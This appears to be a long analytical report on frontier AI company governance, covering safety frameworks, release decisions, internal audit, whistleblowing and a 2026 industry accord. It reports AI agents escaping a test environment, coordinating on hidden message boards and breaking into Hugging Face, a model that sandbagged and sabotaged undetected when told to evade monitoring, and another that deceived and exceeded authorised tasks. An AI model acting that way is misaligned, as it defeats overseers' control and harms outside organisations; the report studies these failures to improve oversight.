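If a biology model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, staff write a report on how it could cause severe harm, what safeguards they plan, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. Safeguards against malicious users might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and giving access only to trusted customers. If the model might cause harm on its own, OpenAI can restrict which systems it can access and monitor its actions. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for models that reach a Critical Capability Level.

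The final step is to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the earlier example of a delayed release, the decision depended on a fall of one percentage point in the probability of disaster. The frameworks give directors little help with such a calculation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve developers' frameworks and found all of them weak at defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

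### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The decision-maker also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it.

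The SSC can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. As written, the framework therefore allows a release without a vote by any director. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework to include the SSC's power to halt a release.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic says its current governance commitments are similar. Of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic had described an executive risk officer's role in detail.

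Google's arrangement is less clear. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before a broad release. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
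|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; the SSC can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A majority of the board |
| Google | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Alphabet's board |

Everyone who decides whether to release a model works for the company that wants to sell it. A framework can still make it harder for them to ignore a warning. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. A chief executive who overrode the group would therefore leave a record that the Safety and Security Committee could ask to see.

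### Security for model weights

A thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, so the frameworks tie the protection of weights to the same thresholds and require it to be in place before release. For a model rated High, OpenAI requires strict limits on access, multi-factor authentication, regular outside audits and staff on call around the clock. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure.

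Anthropic's security recommendations get stricter as models become more dangerous. If a model could help amateurs make known weapons, the developer should guard against opportunistic theft, for instance by controlling third-party software centrally. If it could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to succeed.

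Anthropic adds protection against insiders for a model that could automate AI research. A developer would probably have to divide up access and monitor how it is used so closely that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers could not get around the rules. This is much harder than keeping criminals out, because the security system must also stop the people who build and run it.

However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies do not. On its own, it promises to maintain at least its existing protections against misuse and theft. At the automated-research threshold, it would also pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for signs of insider threats.

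Google recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, but can accept a lower one if it considers that level adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. If the whole industry protected its model weights poorly, Google could meet that standard with equally poor security.

### Models used only inside the company

A model can do harm before release, as in the Hugging Face incident. All three frameworks cover some internal use, but to different degrees.

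- **OpenAI** covers powerful agents even if only its own staff use them. A High cyber model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development.
- **Google** requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. For models that could automate AI research or evade oversight, it also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. Protection of the weights applies in either case.
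- **Anthropic** has a threshold for AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. It promises to describe this risk, and how it monitors its systems, in published Risk Reports.

Google's narrower rule makes sense for misuse, since outsiders cannot get help with a weapon from a model that only staff can use, but it makes less sense for a model that might break out of a test by itself. OpenAI's approach has its own gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, observed that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions.

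Developers test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, so safeguards that begin only at that threshold cannot make the test safe. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools during testing or reinforcement learning.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A February 2026 revision removed this promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, called the revision the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic released four more versions by July.

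Anthropic's explanation is that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and those who stopped lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It now distinguishes between plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for all developers. It would follow the recommendations only if it were confident that other relevant developers were doing so too.

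This is a reasonable argument against stopping indefinitely while rivals catch up. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks to finish a safeguard, which would set a leading company back much less. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

In return, Anthropic must publish Risk Reports explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and it aims to have independent experts review the reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought that the company was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments it found reasonable, but that admitting this openly was better than quietly breaking them later.

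OpenAI softened its framework in a different way in April 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the last one makes its minimum standard depend on how protective that rival is.

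The same revision removed persuasion from the capabilities OpenAI tracks. OpenAI reasoned that political manipulation did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. The company continued to address such manipulation through usage rules and investigations outside the framework.

When judging the risk of misuse, Google can also consider whether rivals' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. Its framework has otherwise become more detailed, and the 2026 revision raised a security standard and added the lower thresholds.

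METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve policies it covered. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Anthropic, however, explained its change.

### Astra

OpenAI's framework described safeguards for High models in detail but contained none for Critical ones. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

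On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had last updated its safety framework in April 2025.

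Part of Astra's training had already stopped for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, so the threshold may have had little to do with that pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 18 the largest planned training run and many other tasks were still on hold, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI isolated Astra's work from the internet and monitored every use of the model with tools. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

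Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. But the company restarted the large training run on August 28 without publishing a new version. Four days later, it formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In an expert-led test, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

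OpenAI concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the remaining 8.5%. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. The company released Astra on September 3 and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

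OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests and carry out some sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI stressed that it had found this mainly by telling the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second line of defence, and it was releasing a more dangerous model that was better at evading it.

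Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the rule. Under a strict reading of "halt further development", OpenAI should have stopped the smaller training runs until it had specified its Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had only a suspicion in early August, and that it set requirements before restarting the largest run and making the formal designation. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the specification, and it sets no minimum level of detail.

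Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them, instead of drawing on existing standards. That seems fair, because within four weeks OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged that Astra met them and released the model. The threshold did lead to extra controls, though, and OpenAI accepted costly delays. OpenAI mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the SSC in its two September announcements, so their part in the decision is unclear.

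OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and had sometimes gone beyond its authorised tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The framework's thresholds measure capability, not behaviour of this kind. The framework lists instruction-following as a possible safeguard but sets no pass mark for it, so the decision depended more on the company's judgement than on a published rule.

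On September 29, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, it described its safeguards for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach and would include practices that go beyond what the law requires.

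| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses |
| Risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of control |
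| Highest cyber level | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Internal models | Powerful agents; Critical models during development | Some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it thinks the model warrants it and testing is available | OpenAI "may" seek it |

Not For Private Gain called the newer document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The criticism is right about halting development. Both documents define the highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop development at that level. The documents differ less on outside testing than the critics suggest, because the Preparedness Framework's promise also depends on OpenAI's judgement.

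The newer framework is broader in other respects. It covers much smaller disasters, as well as manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. However, its plans for manipulation are still exploratory and rely mainly on monitoring after release. OpenAI must also assess the newer framework at least once a year and publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

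### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, which may be why the company left out the duty to halt. In the case of Astra, it is debatable whether OpenAI halted development in August. If the newer framework had included the duty, the company might have had to argue the point with a regulator.

But companies also weakened promises that nobody could enforce. In April 2025, before California's SB 53 became law, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safety requirements in response to less careful rivals. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025 qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate", even though SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026.

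The month after that, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing fits the theory, but the company's explanation, that there was too little regulation, does not. Anthropic also deals with SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document, which should have let it keep a voluntary promise to pause with less legal risk. Competition better explains the decision.

The law also led OpenAI to promise more in some areas. The European code lists manipulation and loss of control as risks that developers must address, and the Frontier Governance Framework includes both. But the duty to halt stayed in a voluntary document, which OpenAI can change more freely. Requiring companies to keep whatever promises they choose to write may therefore encourage them to leave out the most demanding ones. A legislature that wants a duty to halt would probably have to write it into the law.

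## Internal safety teams, auditors and whistleblowers

A safety framework protects people only if staff apply its safeguards and directors find out when staff do not. Most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they need someone else to check. Most listed companies divide this work using the three lines model, in which some employees run the controls on a risk, others check those controls, and independent internal auditors report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that AI companies do the same.

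### One control, three lines

Take the monitoring of AI models under test. The monitor is software that watches what a model does and alerts staff if, for example, it tries to reach the internet without permission. The work divides as follows:

1. The engineers who run the tests also run the monitor. They switch it on, respond to its alerts and stop a test that goes wrong.
2. A risk team checks that the monitor covers every test. It advises and challenges the engineers, but it is still part of management and answers to the chief risk officer.
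3. Internal auditors establish whether the risk team made that check and whether its method was sound. They have no part in the testing and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

The board therefore hears from the chief risk officer about how large the risk is, and from the head of internal audit about how far to trust that assessment.

A gap can get past all three groups. In a hypothetical case, engineers run 400 tests in a quarter but enter only 388 in the company's register, leaving out 12 quick experiments that they thought too minor to register or monitor. The risk team compares the monitor's logs with the register, finds a perfect match and reports full coverage. It does not realise that it sees only what the engineers chose to record, a weakness critics have often found in the second line.

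Auditors who start from the same register will repeat the mistake. They would do better to start from the billing records for computing power, which show all 400 tests. Even then, a random check of 25 tests has a 46% chance of missing all 12. Checking 100 tests lowers that chance to about 3%. Software that compares every billing record with the monitor's logs would find all 12.

A monitor that runs on every test could still miss a model that hides what it is doing. The company's rule for which tests to monitor may also leave out some that need it, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face incident. Auditors who only measure compliance would give a clean report to a company with a bad rule, so they also have to assess whether the rule is adequate.

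The evidence that the three lines model reduces risk is thin. Banks adopted it widely after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. There is a little evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics also worry that when several groups are responsible for a risk, each will leave it to the others.

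### From ethics boards to internal audit

In 2023, IBM and Microsoft cited their ethics boards and review teams as evidence of responsible development. That April, *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, examined what such a board would need in order to reduce serious risks. The board could review releases, advise the directors or check the company's risk management.

The record of ethics boards was discouraging. Google shut down an outside advisory council a week after announcing it. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An internal ethics board learns more about the company, but management can disband it. An external board can have binding powers under a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does over content on Facebook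 and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues expected few AI companies to accept a board with such powers.

A month later, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued for a more conventional solution. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, and they have reasons to play down alarming results. Internal auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased readings. They could also check whether a company was following its safety framework in substance or only in form. Large technology groups such as Alphabet already had internal auditors, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller laboratories such as OpenAI seemed to have none.

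Schuett accepted that auditors would delay releases. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thought auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argued that this could be in a company's own interest, since Alphabet had lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example supports checking a product for embarrassing errors, but it gives companies less reason to check for dangers that would mainly affect outsiders.

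### Designing an internal audit

By December 2025 developers were commissioning outside tests of particular models and obtaining security certificates. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. It sets out four decisions for a company that wants to set up an internal audit function.

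| Decision | Options | What Gomez and colleagues favour |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI models, the systems around them, or governance | A combination, since each kind of audit misses something |
| Staff | In-house, outsourced or mixed | An internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists |
| Frequency | Annual, quarterly, in response to events, or continuous | Different frequencies for different risks |
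| Access | Policies, procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical material | As much as the audit needs, under security controls |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind and stay valid longest, but they can be badly misleading on their own. Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017, had risk registers and incident procedures on paper but had left a known software flaw unrepaired. Tests of an AI model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date as users find new ways around its safeguards, and they don't show whether a thief could copy the weights. An audit of the surrounding systems would cover theft and the monitoring in the earlier example.

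In-house auditors know the company and can examine secrets without taking them outside, though the public may doubt their impartiality. A company that hires former safety staff as auditors should keep them away from controls they recently designed. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may want to sell the company other services, and the company has to share sensitive information with it. With a mixed team, the internal head of audit can restrict the most dangerous material to a few people. A company can change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

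Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas, but AI can change a lot in less than a year. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its models. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. A company can order a rapid review when something unexpected happens, but this usually takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might have Critical cyber capability, so a typical rapid review started at the announcement would have either delayed the release or finished after it. Continuous auditing by software is faster and suits simple comparisons, such as checking test results against monitoring logs, but the software also has to be audited.

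Access largely determines how much an auditor can conclude. At Boeing, audits of daily practice found that staff were systematically failing to follow written procedures. Auditors could not have learned this from the procedures alone. Technical material such as model weights and logs is the riskiest to share, and Gomez and colleagues suggest sharing it in secure rooms, with time limits and recorded sessions. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not examine.

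### What makes a safety team independent

Risk teams and internal auditors are employees, so a chief executive who can appoint, pay and dismiss them can strongly influence what they report. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) compares them with independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A president who controlled the Federal Reserve directly might overheat the economy before each election. Its leaders therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, the law protects them from dismissal without cause, and the bank funds itself with interest on government securities instead of asking Congress for money.

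Caputo applied the comparison to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, on which the board relies for information although the chief executive appoints its members. He suggested three changes:

- **Appointment:** the board would have to approve members of the group, instead of merely being consulted.
- **Removal:** members would have protection against dismissal.
- **Budget:** a fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work.

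The group would also need to report directly to the board, so that executives could not soften its warnings first. This would matter particularly at OpenAI, where the SSC has no publicly known staff of its own.

Protecting safety staff from removal can also protect people who are bad at the job. For ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues proposed allowing removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of a decision a member had made. That seems a sensible rule for safety staff too. AI companies also routinely pay staff partly in stock, which is harder to deal with because a safety reviewer with a secure salary and a large shareholding still gains from a successful launch.

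Executives can also informally influence people they cannot dismiss, as Schuett noted about internal auditors in other industries. They can restructure a team or make its members feel unwelcome. According to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left in the year after the board crisis of November 2023, and the company largely dismantled their teams. Caputo concluded that AI companies would need external regulation even if they adopted his proposals.

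### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of controls they agreed to set up, which correspond fairly closely to the three lines model.

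| Layer of the Accord | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended access to other systems | First line |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that staff fix any problems | Second line, perhaps mixed with the third |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside the company, in addition to the three lines |
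| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives the reports | The board |

The Accord does not clearly require a separate internal audit. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee will hear from "internal and external auditors", but the companies promise only one internal team. If that team both oversees repairs and judges whether they worked, it is reviewing its own work. A company could apparently comply with a risk team that reports daily to the chief executive and occasionally to the directors.

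The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- **By December 31, 2026,** each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- **By January 31, 2027,** it is to have minimum standards for internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

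The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. Auditors could use that month to help make the standards stricter, but a company could also choose an auditor who is likely to accept weak ones.

Board committees will also vary in their independence. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, and its trust elects most of the board. At Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk could replace the members of such a committee even if none of them were executives.

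The signatories did not agree on a common testing or auditing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also names no authority to appoint auditors or receive their findings. The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, an investor who advises him, argued that securities law and other existing laws would punish companies that failed to fix problems their auditors found, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after harm has occurred.

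Sacks has a point, because an auditor's written warning would make it much harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about a danger. But this also gives a company a reason to choose an auditor who writes few warnings. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wanted auditors to report to an independent federal agency instead of to Altman or Amodei.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the Accord probably adds more at the other companies. It also marked a change of direction for the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. The Accord states that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into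 law. Meanwhile, the signatories will meet regularly to agree on best practices. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that these meetings could matter most, if companies take them as permission to discuss safety without breaking antitrust law.

### External auditors and model evaluators

The Accord lets a company hire either an auditor or an evaluator, but they do different work. An evaluator tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. In the monitoring example, an evaluator might test whether a model can slip past the monitor. An auditor would find out whether engineers ran the monitor on every test, who approved any exceptions and whether the board heard about them. METR, which has evaluated models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, sees itself as a research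 organisation, not an auditor.

Model evaluations alone are a weak basis for trusting a company. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to learn much from the results beyond the settings tested. An audit avoids part of this problem because it also covers the company's decisions and security, which an outsider can check through records and interviews.

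*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover the whole company, including models that only staff use. Auditors would need access to the internals of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and staff. The auditors would choose their own tests and publish at least a summary, and directors would receive the full report. Each finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, which could be within days for a frequently updated model.

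They also propose four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only this level. The second level requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

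Auditors' independence depends partly on who pays them. Companies usually pay their own auditors, who may go easy on a client they want to keep. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for favourable terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

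A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, does not meet that standard. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's specialist AI business will lead the work, with access similar to an employee's.

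METR also has a six-person team at Anthropic with employee-level access. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. He is probably right about a full audit, but six well-informed people could investigate a few important questions thoroughly.

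OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026, and said that their work would support its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
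- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's and METR's tasks come closest to the Accord's third layer, because both include checking whether safeguards work. Goodfire's task sounds more like technical help. None of the four has a published brief to examine how OpenAI's executives and directors decide on a release.

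Altman promised in September that evaluators would have employee-level access, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the terms gave them much less. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed in October.

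thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise but thought the four were good choices for valuable work that nobody had forced on the company. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts weaken its conclusions. If Apollo uses that right, readers will at least know what it was unable to establish.

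### Whistleblowing inside companies

Employees often know where an auditor should look. An engineer who learns that colleagues have been switching off a monitor may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of dismissal. Schuett suggested that internal auditors act as a contact point for such employees, because the auditors are independent of management but still inside the company. The engineer could tell them about a dangerous flaw without making it public, and they could take it to the board.

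OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former employees from speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and not to disclose that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, though the threat alone could silence people, and it released most former employees from the promise.

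The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these concentrate on illegal conduct, while the law did not yet cover many of AI's risks. They asked companies to do four things:

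- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using people's shares to punish it
- provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept because technical details in a public warning could help a rival or an attacker, and the employee may be wrong about the danger. The signatories tried to limit these risks by asking for good internal channels first. A company that provides channels its staff trust should face fewer public disclosures.

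OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches, and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Publishing these policies lets employees read the terms before they need them and lets outsiders criticise them. Yet in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. California has since added legal protection for some employees.

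These policies do not settle how freely staff can talk to outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

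Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages, and the two accounts may not conflict, since an employee who sends an evaluator evidence of a safety problem may also be breaking a confidentiality rule. A company that invites evaluators in could reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance what staff may tell them.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, signed a month after the dismissals, permits some conversations with employees but limits what Apollo can publish from them. Apollo must either establish the information independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal but not what the employee said.

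## How the structures performed in incidents and outside ratings

On July 8, 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and over the next five days broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are unusually good evidence of how company governance works under strain, because much of what staff knew, and when, is now public. Outside ratings cover more companies but rely largely on what those companies publish.

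### Warnings inside OpenAI

The sequence below comes from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, both of which OpenAI published on August 26, 2026. The agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
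| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody had to stop the test |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
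| July 19–20 | A new alert led to files containing Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then went public on July 21 |

At least two groups of employees had come across the agents' messages before the outage. The leaders who dealt with the outage were apparently unaware of the message board and did not see why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as an ordinary security fault. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

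OpenAI has not said who made the final decision on June 27 or who approved the restart on July 7. There is no public sign that either decision went to the chief executive or a director. Not For Private Gain called the intrusion foreseeable and avoidable, and quoted an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

Stopping one test in June would have cost OpenAI very little compared with the $300 million delay in the earlier example, so investors' wish for profit is a poor explanation for the decision to continue. Pressure to keep research moving may have played a part, but the staff seem mainly to have misjudged how serious the behaviour was. A duty to the mission changes what decision-makers care about, but it does little when they do not realise they are making a safety decision.

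OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it was not running on these hacking tests. OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

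That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has refined its monitoring with hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, and staff who received an alert on June 27 let the test continue.

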